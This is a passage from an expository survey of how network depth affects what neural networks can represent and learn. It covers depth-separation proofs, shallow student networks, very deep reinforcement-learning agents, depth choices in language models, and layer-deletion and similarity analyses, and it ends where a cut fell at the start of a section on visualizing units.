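Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, give a clear example of this using the Cantor set. The construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. The network must distinguish points in the 2^n remaining pieces from points in the gaps. A deep network can do this much as it computes Telgarsky's sawtooth. Each pair of layers folds one half of the set onto the other, so the next pair can process them together. A network of depth 2n + 1 and width 10 is enough, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.

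Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps the examples come from. If many lie in the large gaps from the first few rounds, a shallow network can already classify most points correctly. In the hardest version, every gap example comes from the tiny gaps of the last round. The network starts with random weights, and its output is a line with a limited number of bends. After m rounds the remaining pieces have a total length of only (2/3)^m, so for large enough m there is very probably no bend inside any of them, and the output is straight across each piece. In this version, each piece also contains equal numbers of both kinds of example, spread symmetrically around the same midpoint. A small change to the weights therefore shifts the average output equally for both kinds, so the effects on the error cancel and the gradient is exactly zero.

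By their formula, a network of depth 91 and width 10, which could solve the 45-round task perfectly, has at least a 99 per cent chance of starting with a zero gradient and an error rate of one half. This is an extreme example, because the gaps in that task are about 3 × 10⁻²² wide, finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve over most of the interval. Real training estimates the gradient from random batches of examples, which would make the weights drift a little, but the gradient is also zero at almost all nearby weights.

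Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained networks on a milder task, a two-dimensional Cantor set after five rounds, with 50,000 training points. When the gap examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better and used their parameters more efficiently, and a wide enough depth-5 network made almost no errors. When the examples came mostly from the fine gaps, the best depth-5 network did far worse. Three of the four kinds of fractal they tried showed this effect, but in the fourth, the Sierpinski triangle, it disappeared once the networks were wide enough. They conjectured that gradient descent cannot train a deep network on any task where shallow networks do hardly better than chance.

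Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved a version of the conjecture for a much wider class of functions. At the start of training, the gradient for a weight depends on how well the target function correlates with the network's sensitivity to that weight, meaning how much the output changes when the weight does. With ordinary starting weights, this sensitivity varies only gradually from one input to the next, and a depth-3 network can approximate any function that varies gradually. If the target correlated noticeably with one of the sensitivities, a depth-3 network that approximated this sensitivity would predict the target slightly better than chance. So if no depth-3 network can beat chance even slightly, every gradient must be tiny, and Malach and colleagues show that the network being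 trained then makes almost no progress in any polynomial number of steps.

Telgarsky's sawtooth can be turned into a yes-or-no function by testing whether its value is above ½. A deep network can represent this function, but the training gradient is so small that a computer would round it to zero.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, averaged over all possible inputs. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon had shown that training on one example at a time can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so an equally general result for that kind of training would need unproved assumptions from cryptography. The theorem also requires a smooth nonlinear function in place of ReLU, and it treats the number of inputs as fixed, so the functions it rules out are extremely steep. It does not cover Eldan and Shamir's radial function, since depth-2 networks seem able to approximate it roughly. Malach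 and colleagues left open whether a deeper network could learn that function accurately.

Training can fail even when a shallow network could solve the task. For example, a depth-2 network of modest size can compute the parity of a secret subset of the input bits, but no efficient method that learns only from averages over the data can discover the subset. If the conjecture holds in general, deep networks succeed only on tasks where shallow networks already do fairly well. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz remark that shallow networks often do fairly well on real data.

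### Image classifiers and shallow students

Kaiming He and colleagues found that adding layers to a plain network could make it less accurate on real photographs. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, their plain 34-layer network misclassified about 28.5 per cent of new photographs, compared with 27.9 per cent for an 18-layer one. Adding residual connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 per cent and left the 18-layer network's at 27.9. In this comparison the connections added no parameters and did not enlarge the receptive fields, so they most likely helped by making the deeper network easier to train.

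If depth mainly affects how easily a network trains, a shallow network might match a deep one given better training. Ba and Caruana (2014) tested this in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* by training shallow "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of deep "teacher" networks. A teacher's outputs contain more information than labels because they score the plausibility of every possible answer, including the wrong ones, while a label identifies only the correct answer.

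The main test used TIMIT, a set of speech recordings, and the network had to identify the individual sounds. All the networks in the table are fully connected. The student networks learned from the averaged scores of nine deep convolutional networks.

| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
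| One hidden layer | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer | Teachers' scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer | Teachers' scores | 180 million | 20.0% |

The 12-million-parameter student slightly outperformed the deep network of the same size, using the same recordings. A shallow network can therefore be this accurate, but ordinary training on labels had not found the weights for it. The deep network in the table learned from labels alone, however, and might also have improved with teachers. A single deep convolutional network with 13 million parameters had an error of 19.5 per cent, lower than any student's.

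Photographs were harder for the students. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, Ba and Caruana had to give the student a convolutional layer and about 70 million parameters, over 30 times as many as one of its teachers. The student reached 85.8 per cent accuracy, while that teacher reached 88 per cent.

In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to Be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with stronger teachers and equal parameter budgets. The teachers were 16 networks with eight convolutional layers each, which together reached 93.8 per cent accuracy. All students were trained on the same altered copies of the images in the same order. For each combination of depth and size, an automatic search set the learning rate, the scale of the starting weights and the widths of the layers. The convolutional students also had one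 fully connected hidden layer.

| Student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 2 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
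| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

A student network with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters did slightly better than one with a single convolutional layer and over 30 times as many parameters. In students without convolutional layers, accuracy stopped improving after two or three hidden layers, then fell as more were added. Extra layers therefore helped mainly when they were convolutional.

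Urban and colleagues also trained the 10-million-parameter convolutional networks on ordinary labels, which gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from difficulty in training. Four convolutional layers beat one by 7.2 percentage points (91.8 against 84.6 per cent). With teachers, the difference shrank to 5.3 points, so better training removed about a quarter of the advantage of depth. The rest could still include training problems that a teacher doesn't fix. Urban and colleagues point out that although a shallow student's success proves that a shallow solution exists, its failure may only be due to bad training.

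Depth and pooling also vary together in the table. The students with one, two and three convolutional layers have one, two and three pooling layers respectively, so each increase in depth also enlarges the receptive field and makes the network more tolerant of shifts. Only the step from three to four convolutional layers leaves the pooling unchanged, and it adds between 0.3 and 0.7 points at the sizes shown. This gain may be small because pooling accounts for much of the earlier gains, or because the students were already close to their teachers' accuracy.

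In 2021 Ankit Goyal and colleagues showed that even on ImageNet, a network can be accurate without being very deep. Their network, ParNet, has only 12 layers and processes the image in parallel branches at different resolutions. It classified over 80 per cent of new photographs correctly, which is usually associated with much deeper networks, but it needed more parameters and arithmetic than deep networks of similar accuracy.

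In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) varied the depth of non-convolutional residual networks on CIFAR-10 while keeping every starting weight the same. Merging two successive residual blocks into one wider block changes the output from x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) to x + f₁(x) + f₂(x), so the second part can no longer use the result of the first. Zhou and Bordelon split a fixed set of 576 hidden units into more and more successive blocks and compared each network's output with that of the most finely divided version. The difference generally shrank as the number of blocks grew. Beyond a certain point, dividing the same units into more layers hardly changes what these networks compute.

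### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task, such as moving a simulated robot, by trial and error. Its networks usually have two to five layers, and earlier attempts to deepen them had brought little benefit. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with networks of 4 to 1,024 layers to reach goals, such as a place in a maze, without demonstrations or intermediate rewards.

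Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a "critic" and an "actor". The critic has two networks. One turns the robot's situation and a possible action into a list of 64 numbers, and the other does the same for a goal. Training brings the two lists closer if the robot later reached that goal on the same run, and pushes them apart if the goal comes from a different run. The actor is a network that learns to choose actions whose lists are close to the current goal's. All the networks have residual connections and a step that rescales each layer's activity.

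The table gives the average number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal. The "ant" is a four-legged robot.

| Task | Depth 4 | Depth 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Wang and colleagues summarize the gains as 2- to 50-fold. The ratio for the big humanoid maze is about 1,000, but only because the shallow agent almost never reached the goal. The deep agent still spent less than 6 per cent of its time at the goal.

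Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for the ant in its big maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped one. The humanoid's behaviour also changed with depth. At depth 4 it fell or threw itself towards the goal, while at depth 16 it walked upright. At depth 256, the humanoid in the U-shaped maze learned to vault over the wall instead of going round it. Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, though only the critic was that deep. Wang and colleagues kept the actor at 512 layers because a 1,024-layer actor became unstable at the start of training.

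More parameters cannot explain these gains. In all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared width with depth, a network of depth 8 and width 256 beat one of depth 4 and width 2,048, even though the wider network has more parameters. The parameter count grows with the square of the width but only linearly with depth, because there are W² weights between two layers of width W. One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the paper's figures are correct: about 35 million parameters for depth 4 and width 2,048, and about 2 million for depth 32 and width 256.

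Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison further because an agent that acts better also gathers better data. To separate depth's effect on learning from its effect on data collection, Wang and colleagues let one agent collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent's network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped both in collecting good data and in learning from it.

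Another test suggests that the deeper networks combined short routes into longer ones. Wang and colleagues trained the ant only on goals up to 3 units away, then tested it on goals farther around the U-shaped maze. The depth-4 agent reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units from the start, whereas the depth-64 agent sometimes reached the farthest. In another maze, the depth-4 critic's estimates appeared to reflect straight-line distance through a wall, while the depth-64 critic's estimates followed the path around it.

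The benefit of extra layers depends heavily on the training method. Three versions of standard algorithms gained nothing from more than four layers. When the agent learned from a fixed collection of earlier runs, going from 4 to 64 layers made performance much worse in two of three environments. Replacing the networks' smoother nonlinear function with ReLU also greatly reduced the gains. Great depth improved the contrastive method's results on the two humanoid mazes, but soft actor-critic, one of the standard algorithms, performed about as well there with an ordinary small network as the contrastive method did with 64 layers.

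The deeper agents also used far more computation. In the U-shaped humanoid maze, training took about 3 hours at depth 4 and 134 hours at depth 1,024. But extra computation alone was not enough, since the wide networks did more arithmetic than the depth-8 networks that beat them.

### Language models of a fixed size

Designers of language models usually set a parameter budget, then decide how many layers to divide it among. "Layer" here means a transformer layer, which contains several sets of weights. An influential 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that performance depends mainly on the total number of parameters and only weakly on a model's shape. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue that shape matters more than that study found and that many large models are too deep. They trained 30 transformers, five of which had about 1.1 billion parameters.

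| Layers | Width | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 1.21 billion | 2.847 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 1.11 billion | 2.821 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 1.08 billion | 2.839 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 1.14 billion | 2.897 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 1.11 billion | 2.978 |

The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The 80-layer model gave the right token about 15 per cent less probability, on average, than the 24-layer one. The differences between models with 12 to 48 layers were much smaller. Models of about 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, with the best result at 40 layers. At around 7 billion parameters, a 32-layer model beat a 64-layer one.

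The unequal parameter totals do not explain why the deepest models did worst. Each total includes the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, which are larger in wide models. By Fahim and Karim's formula, the layers alone hold about 1.01 billion parameters in the 80-layer model and about 0.92 billion in the 24-layer model.

A more serious problem is that every model ran only once, with the same random seed and the same peak learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A learning rate that suits 24 layers may not suit 80. The models also lacked the scaling methods that other researchers use to stabilize very deep transformers, and Fahim and Karim acknowledge that these methods might increase the best depth.

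Some of Fahim and Karim's other results resemble what He and colleagues saw in plain networks. At a fixed width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. The higher loss of the deeper models again reflects a failure of training, or perhaps chance. Fahim and Karim also attribute it to training. They measured gradients that shrank as they passed back to the early layers, and shrank faster in narrower models.

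Their advice for much larger models is less convincing. They estimate that a model of width W should have at most about 2.43 ln W layers, which would make the 96-layer GPT-3 about four times too deep. But their own best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and the rule allows at most about 19 for its width.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, recommended the opposite when designing a small language model for the Chinese video platform Bilibili. They compared a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer model. Both had 1.01 billion parameters, not counting the token tables, and used the same amount of computation. The deeper model scored consistently higher, and they chose 36 layers for the final design. They tried only these two depths and don't know at what depth the benefit ends.

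These results can both be right, because nine layers is fewer than Fahim and Karim tried at this size, and 36 falls in the range where their losses hardly changed. A billion-parameter model may do badly with very few layers and also, at least under one standard training recipe, with very many. Li and colleagues give another reason to be careful about the recipe, since raising the peak learning rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved its scores throughout training, with no change in its shape.

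The best depth also depends on the data. Zhou and Bordelon trained transformers of equal size on Tiny Shakespeare, a text of about a million characters, and the one with a single wide layer reached the lowest training loss. When they trained models based on OpenAI's GPT-2 on a much larger collection of text, those with 12 or 24 layers did far better than those with one. The Shakespeare comparison used one run for each combination of depth and width, and a low training loss on such a short text may partly reflect memorization. Zhou and Bordelon write that the field lacks "even a reliable intuition, for when depth should beat width".

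### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Changing a network's depth always changes something else too. The layers of a transformer hold about 12DW² parameters, where D is the number of layers and W the width. To go from 12 layers to 80 with about the same number of parameters, Fahim and Karim had to cut the width from 2,560 to 1,024. Their deepest model is therefore their narrowest, and each of its layers passes on only 40 per cent as many numbers as a layer in the 12-layer model. If they had kept the width constant, every added layer would have added parameters.

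Two transformers of different depths with the same number of parameters need roughly the same amount of arithmetic to train on the same text, but they differ in memory use and running time. Li and colleagues note that the memory for storing each layer's results during training grows with depth times width, so at a fixed number of parameters the deeper model needs more memory. Layers also have to run one after another, which can make deeper networks slower. Ba and Caruana's shallow students trained in one or two hours, while their deep networks took between 8 and 12, even though some of the students were larger. Networks of different shapes cannot be matched on parameters, memory and running time all at once, so a fair comparison has to state which of them it holds fixed.

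A fair comparison of depths needs the same training examples at each depth, and a separate search for the best learning rate and starting weights. Urban and colleagues came closest to this by searching automatically for every combination of depth and size. Training each network several times from different random starts would show how much of a difference is due to chance. Researchers need to test more than two depths to see whether the benefit of extra layers levels off.

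Extra layers in a convolutional network usually enlarge its receptive field, so comparisons of depth must also control for the field's size. Designers can use larger kernels or more pooling in the shallower network, or give the deeper network's added layers 1 × 1 kernels, which leave the field unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the networks should also learn from shared data, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with a separate collector.

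Ease of training is the hardest condition to equalize because depth itself affects it. Residual connections and a well-chosen learning rate reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Training every network once on labels and once on a teacher's scores, as Urban and colleagues did, gives a partial estimate of how much ease of training affects the results. For a fair comparison, the deep and shallow networks should have the same teacher.

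## Removing, reordering and comparing layers

Training networks of different depths can show whether extra layers help, but not how the layers of a trained network work together. To study that, researchers delete or swap layers after training, or measure how much the activity changes from one layer to the next.

### Eight paths through three blocks

The best-known early experiments of this kind date from 2016. Veit and colleagues carried them out on residual networks. With input x and three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃, the output is

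x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)))

A residual network with three blocks has eight paths from input to output, because each block can be used or skipped. One path skips every block, three go through a single block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Deleting the second block cuts the four paths that use it and leaves the other four intact. A plain network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

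On CIFAR-10, deleting any single layer of a plain 15-layer VGG network reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting a single block of a 110-layer residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the blocks that reduce the image's resolution, whose removal did only modest harm. Swapping random pairs of blocks raised the error smoothly as the order moved further from the original.

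Veit and colleagues compared the paths to an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined, so that losing one does little harm. The comparison is only approximate, because the eight paths do not produce eight separate answers. The third block receives the sum of everything before it, and because the block is nonlinear, its response to that sum generally differs from what it would give by responding to each part separately and adding the results. The network also performed much worse without ten of its 54 blocks, with the error rising from about 6 per cent to around 20.

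Veit and colleagues also measured which paths matter in training. Over 95 per cent of paths go through 19 to 35 of the 54 blocks, but the gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in it. They multiplied the number of paths of each length by the typical gradient on one of them, and found that almost all the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers. These paths make up only 0.45 per cent of the total. When they trained a network with just 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that it learned only through short paths, its error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for ordinary training. The choice of blocks changed from batch to batch, however, so this does not show that a network with only 23 blocks would have done as well.

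Most recent work studies transformers and measures the dependence between layers more directly than these experiments did. Some current image networks also tolerate deletion. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed a fifth of the 40 blocks of DINOv2, a large image transformer, without retraining it. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 per cent of its original value. How much they could remove depended on the architecture, and they could remove the most from DINOv2.

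### Measuring the similarity of two layers

A gentler method leaves the network intact and compares the activity of two layers on the same images. Comparing them unit by unit would not work, because the layers may have different widths, and the fifth unit of one has no special relation to the fifth unit of another. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares relations between images instead. For 1,000 images, it builds a 1,000 × 1,000 table for each layer, in which each entry measures how similarly the layer responds to a pair of images. It then adjusts each table so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two adjusted tables, and K·L means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, then

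CKA = K·L / √((K·K)(L·L))

The result lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 if the pairs of images that produce similar activity in one layer also do so in the other. Shuffling a layer's units or doubling all its activity does not change the result.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used CKA to compare every pair of layers in residual networks of many depths and widths. The deepest and widest networks had long runs of layers with almost the same representation, which they called block structure. Similar runs appeared in smaller networks trained on less data, so they seem to arise when a network is large relative to its training set. Within a run, simple classifiers trained on each layer's activity hardly improved from one layer to the next, and deleting residual blocks there had little effect on accuracy.

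In this case, the layers that could be removed seem to have added little accuracy in the first place. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.5 per cent with 32 layers, 94.3 with 110 and 94.4 with 164. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories, accuracy at the same depths was 71.2, 74.0 and 73.9 per cent.

But a high CKA score does not mean that layers do nothing. Inside the runs, Nguyen and colleagues found that ReLU units switched on and off much as they did elsewhere, so each layer still transformed its input nonlinearly. The high scores came mostly from one dominant direction in the activity, and removing it eliminated most of the similarity. Nguyen and Raghu (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the direction to a small group of images that share simple visual statistics. The images in this group could change when training started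 from different random weights. Two layers can therefore look nearly identical under CKA because they respond alike to a few images, even if they differ on the rest.

Residual connections also raise the similarity score between layers, because they carry activity forward unchanged. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that layers throughout an image transformer resemble one another, while convolutional residual networks have more distinct stages. When they trained transformers without the residual connections in one block, the layers before that block had very little similarity to those after it. Performance fell by 4 per cent when the block was in the middle, so the network kept most of its performance without such uniform layers.

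Raghu and colleagues also compared layers across the two architectures and found that the first half of a convolutional network's layers resembled roughly the first quarter of a transformer's. A likely reason is that a transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first layer, while a convolutional network's receptive fields grow over many layers. The same number of layers can therefore take the processing further in one architecture than in another.

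### The two halves of a language model

In a language model, the residual connections keep a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this total as input and adds its output to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this process mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta.

They measured a layer's contribution by dividing the size of what it adds by the size of the total it receives. This is ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where h is the total before the layer, h′ is the total after it, and the bars give the length of a vector (a list of numbers treated as an arrow). Contributions were fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the total grows as layers add to it. The contributions also changed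 direction near the middle. In much of the first half they pointed partly against the total, which suggests that layers were erasing information. Afterwards they pointed along it, strengthening what was already there.

Csordás and colleagues tested how much layers depend on one another by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the contributions of later layers changed. Those contributions changed a great deal when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and much less when it was in the second half, although skipping a layer in either half affected the model's predictions about equally. The later layers therefore matter to the predictions but depend little on one another.

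A variant of the test skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model made hardly any difference, apart from a few at the very top. The outputs of these second-half layers help to predict the next token, but the model barely uses them for later tokens.

The logit lens shows the prediction as it forms by applying the model's final output step to the activity of an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. In Llama, these early predictions started to approach the final one at around the same point in the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of the model mostly refines its next-token prediction.

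Researchers expected harder problems to draw on later layers, since a transformer can use an intermediate result only in the layers after it. They tested this by calculating the average position of the layers that most affected later tokens, using 20 examples at each level of difficulty. The average did not move noticeably for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required linking more facts. In another test, they replaced one token's activity at a given layer with an uninformative average. In a simple sum, all the numbers stayed important until about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the sum step by step across its layers, the numbers for the later steps should have mattered for longer.

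Most of the results in the paper come from only ten problems, drawn at random from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Because some layers may be needed only rarely, the skipping test takes the largest effect across the ten problems, but it would still miss a computation that none of them requires. Not all models behave like Llama. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to gather information independently until about layer 40, where the model began to combine it. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so transformers do not always use a fixed depth.

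In a further experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one does not. They took two Qwen 2.5 models, with 28 and 48 layers, and trained a linear map (a table of weights with no nonlinear step) to predict each layer of the larger model from each layer of the smaller, making 1,344 maps in all. The best predictions generally came from layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. They concluded that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. However, they compared only one pair of models, and the maps' error is an average over all the activity in a layer, so a new computation that accounts for a small part of that activity might barely affect the error.

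### How many layers count?

A trained network's effective depth is the number of its layers that build on one another's results, by a given measure. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses cut-off points to turn the tests on Llama into numbers. For the direction measure, the cut-off is where layers' contributions switch from opposing the running total to strengthening it. The paper also uses two versions of the logit lens. The first places the cut-off at the layer where the difference between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum. The second places it at the layer where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30 per cent.

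The table gives the effective share of layers in four Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K.

| Model | Layers | Direction | Logit lens, difference | Logit lens, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

On any one measure, the share of effective layers changes fairly little with size, so larger models have more effective layers and also more ineffective ones. The share depends more on the choice of measure. About a quarter of the largest model's layers are ineffective by the first measure, but only a twentieth are by the last. None of the three measures directly tests whether one layer depends on another. The logit lens finds the point where the output step can read the answer, but a layer may hold useful results before the output step can read them.

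Hu and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length, and found no consistent increase in effective depth. They suggest that the reasoning models do better because they write out more steps, which would fit the proofs about written intermediate results. Effective depth was also much the same for everyday sentence completion, school mathematics and competition problems. But they describe their measures as somewhat unstable. One reasoning model's effective depth, by the first logit-lens measure, ended at layer 20 on sentence completion, layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on competition problems.

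Other researchers have since applied similar tests to other tasks and models. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) measured effective depth during multi-step tasks and found a much larger gap between measures in Qwen3 and MiniMax-M2 than in GLM-4.5-Air. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein sequence models and found that a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation, while the rest made small refinements.

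The training method also affects how much a model relies on its late layers. Some methods start with a shallow transformer and add layers during training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that skipping late layers harmed models grown this way substantially more than conventionally trained ones. Depth alone therefore does not explain why many language models depend only weakly on their late layers.

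### Removable does not mean unnecessary

Deleting a layer is an unreliable test of whether the network needed it. The test can make a necessary layer look unnecessary, or an unnecessary one look necessary.

Deleting a layer can make it look more important than it is, because the next layer then receives activity unlike its inputs in training. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) studied eight transformers that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. They replaced half of each model's blocks with a single linear map, fitted to approximate those blocks' effect on the activity. Across 171 data sets, the typical loss was at most 0.002 in AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. When they kept only one block, several models still did well with the map in place, but most fell to chance without it.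 This shows that the missing blocks had been doing something necessary, though a linear map could reproduce much of it.

*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found a similar problem in a recurrent language model, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Cutting the number of repetitions made its predictions much worse, but further repetitions contributed almost nothing. The cut did damage mainly because it changed the statistics of the model's activity, which the output step was not calibrated for, and removed a second, distinct group of layers. The model was still undertrained, and another model trained with varying numbers of repetitions behaved quite differently.

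Deletion can also make a component look less important than it is, if another component can take over its role. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, tested this for attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer layer that each collect information from other positions. They switched off one head, then adjusted the strength of another in the same layer and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The best substitute repaired an average of 34 per cent of the damage in the smallest of four image transformers and 60 per cent in the largest, partly because there were more heads to choose from.

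Chen and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch to compare added depth with added width. Going from 12 to 18 layers improved the model's predictions, while the average repair stayed at about 21 per cent. Widening the 12-layer model by half raised the average repair to 25 per cent. In this comparison, extra depth created fewer interchangeable heads than extra width, although a 9-layer model had more of them than either deeper model. The tests cover heads within a layer, so they do not show whether whole layers can replace one another.

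A layer that is redundant after training may still have been useful during it. Extra layers might make a good solution easier to find, as the teacher networks did for Ba and Caruana's shallow students. Cannistraci and Vogt tested this by training shallower networks from the start, using a small version of one of their models. A network trained with 6 layers matched the one trained with 12, and networks trained at other depths came within 0.011 AUROC of the 12-layer network compressed to the same depth. In this setting, the removable layers were unnecessary even during training. Cannistraci and Vogt leave open whether the same holds for much deeper models. When they reduced larger models to one block, the worst average loss among six of them, 0.128, was on a data set whose answers follow a logical rule, which suggests that some tasks need the layers.

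The available evidence suggests that depth helps large language models. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 models from a public leaderboard and found that those with more layers tended to score higher, even after adjusting for two measures of width. They did not adjust for the amount of training data, so this evidence is weaker than the fixed-budget comparisons. It does show that deeper models have tended to do better despite the apparent waste in their later layers.

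### Composition or refinement

There are two main ways to interpret these results. The first is that each layer combines earlier features into new ones. For example, to name the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, a model might first work out that the country is Peru, then look up Peru's currency. The second step cannot start until the first has finished, so deleting or swapping the layers that carry them out should ruin the answer.

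On the other reading, the layers gradually improve an early estimate. Similarly, an old method for finding the square root of 2 repeatedly replaces a guess g with the average of g and 2/g, so a first guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. Leaving out one step makes the answer a little less accurate, and each step improves the guess less than the one before. Veit and colleagues saw a similar pattern in residual networks, as did Csordás and colleagues in the second half of Llama. In the first half of Llama, later layers do depend on earlier ones, so composition is more plausible there, and a model may well use both composition and gradual improvement.

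Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured directly what layers produce only in combination. For two layers, this is f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x), the difference that the first layer makes to the second layer's output. For three, they ran all eight combinations, which correspond to the eight paths above. They took the result with all three layers, subtracted the results of the three pairs, added back those of the three single layers, and subtracted the unchanged input. If the layers work independently, the answer is zero.

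They applied this to groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven language models, using copies saved during training. The joint part grew in every case, relative to the output of the last layer in the group. In Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer research model, it rose from 0.11 to 0.54 for groups of three and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. (It can exceed 1 because the calculation combines outputs from several altered versions of the network.)

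Kim and Lim then subtracted the joint part from the running total and let the model continue. They measured the harm by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For a group of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint part raised perplexity 809-fold, while subtracting a random direction of the same size doubled it. The joint part did more harm than the random direction in all 35 combinations of model and group size. The increases were much smaller in one model, Amber-7B, where subtracting the joint part for groups of three raised perplexity 1.8-fold, against 1.05-fold for the random direction.

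The layers of these language models therefore depend on one another. But dependence alone does not show that later layers build new features, because each step of the square-root method also depends entirely on the previous result. Kim and Lim also caution that they cannot tell whether this coordination improves models or merely develops as models learn harder tasks.

A network that repeats one operation, whether refinement or something else, may still need to be deep. Telgarsky's sawtooth, which a deep network makes by repeating one simple step, is an example. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compared trained transformers of different depths with a theoretical network that performs a known seven-step computation on the same artificial data. The deeper transformers spread the computation over all their layers, much as the larger Qwen model seemed to do, but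 a transformer still needed a minimum number of layers to make the best possible predictions.

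## Pictures of what each layer responds to

Deleting layers or comparing their activity shows how much the layers depend on one another, but not what their units detect. The familiar account of layers detecting edges, textures, parts and objects comes mostly from pictures of what single units respond to. Researchers make these pictures in three main ways.

### Three ways to picture a unit

The simplest way to picture what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the few that produce the strongest response. These photographs, called dataset examples, are usually cropped to the unit's receptive field. Their weakness is that they show everything in the field, whether or not it affected the unit's response. If nine photographs all show dogs on lawns, the unit may be detecting dogs or grass.

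Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a way to pick out the relevant part of each photograph. They traced a unit's response back to the pixels through a "deconvolutional network", which reuses the original network's weights and needs no training of its own. For one photograph, the steps are:

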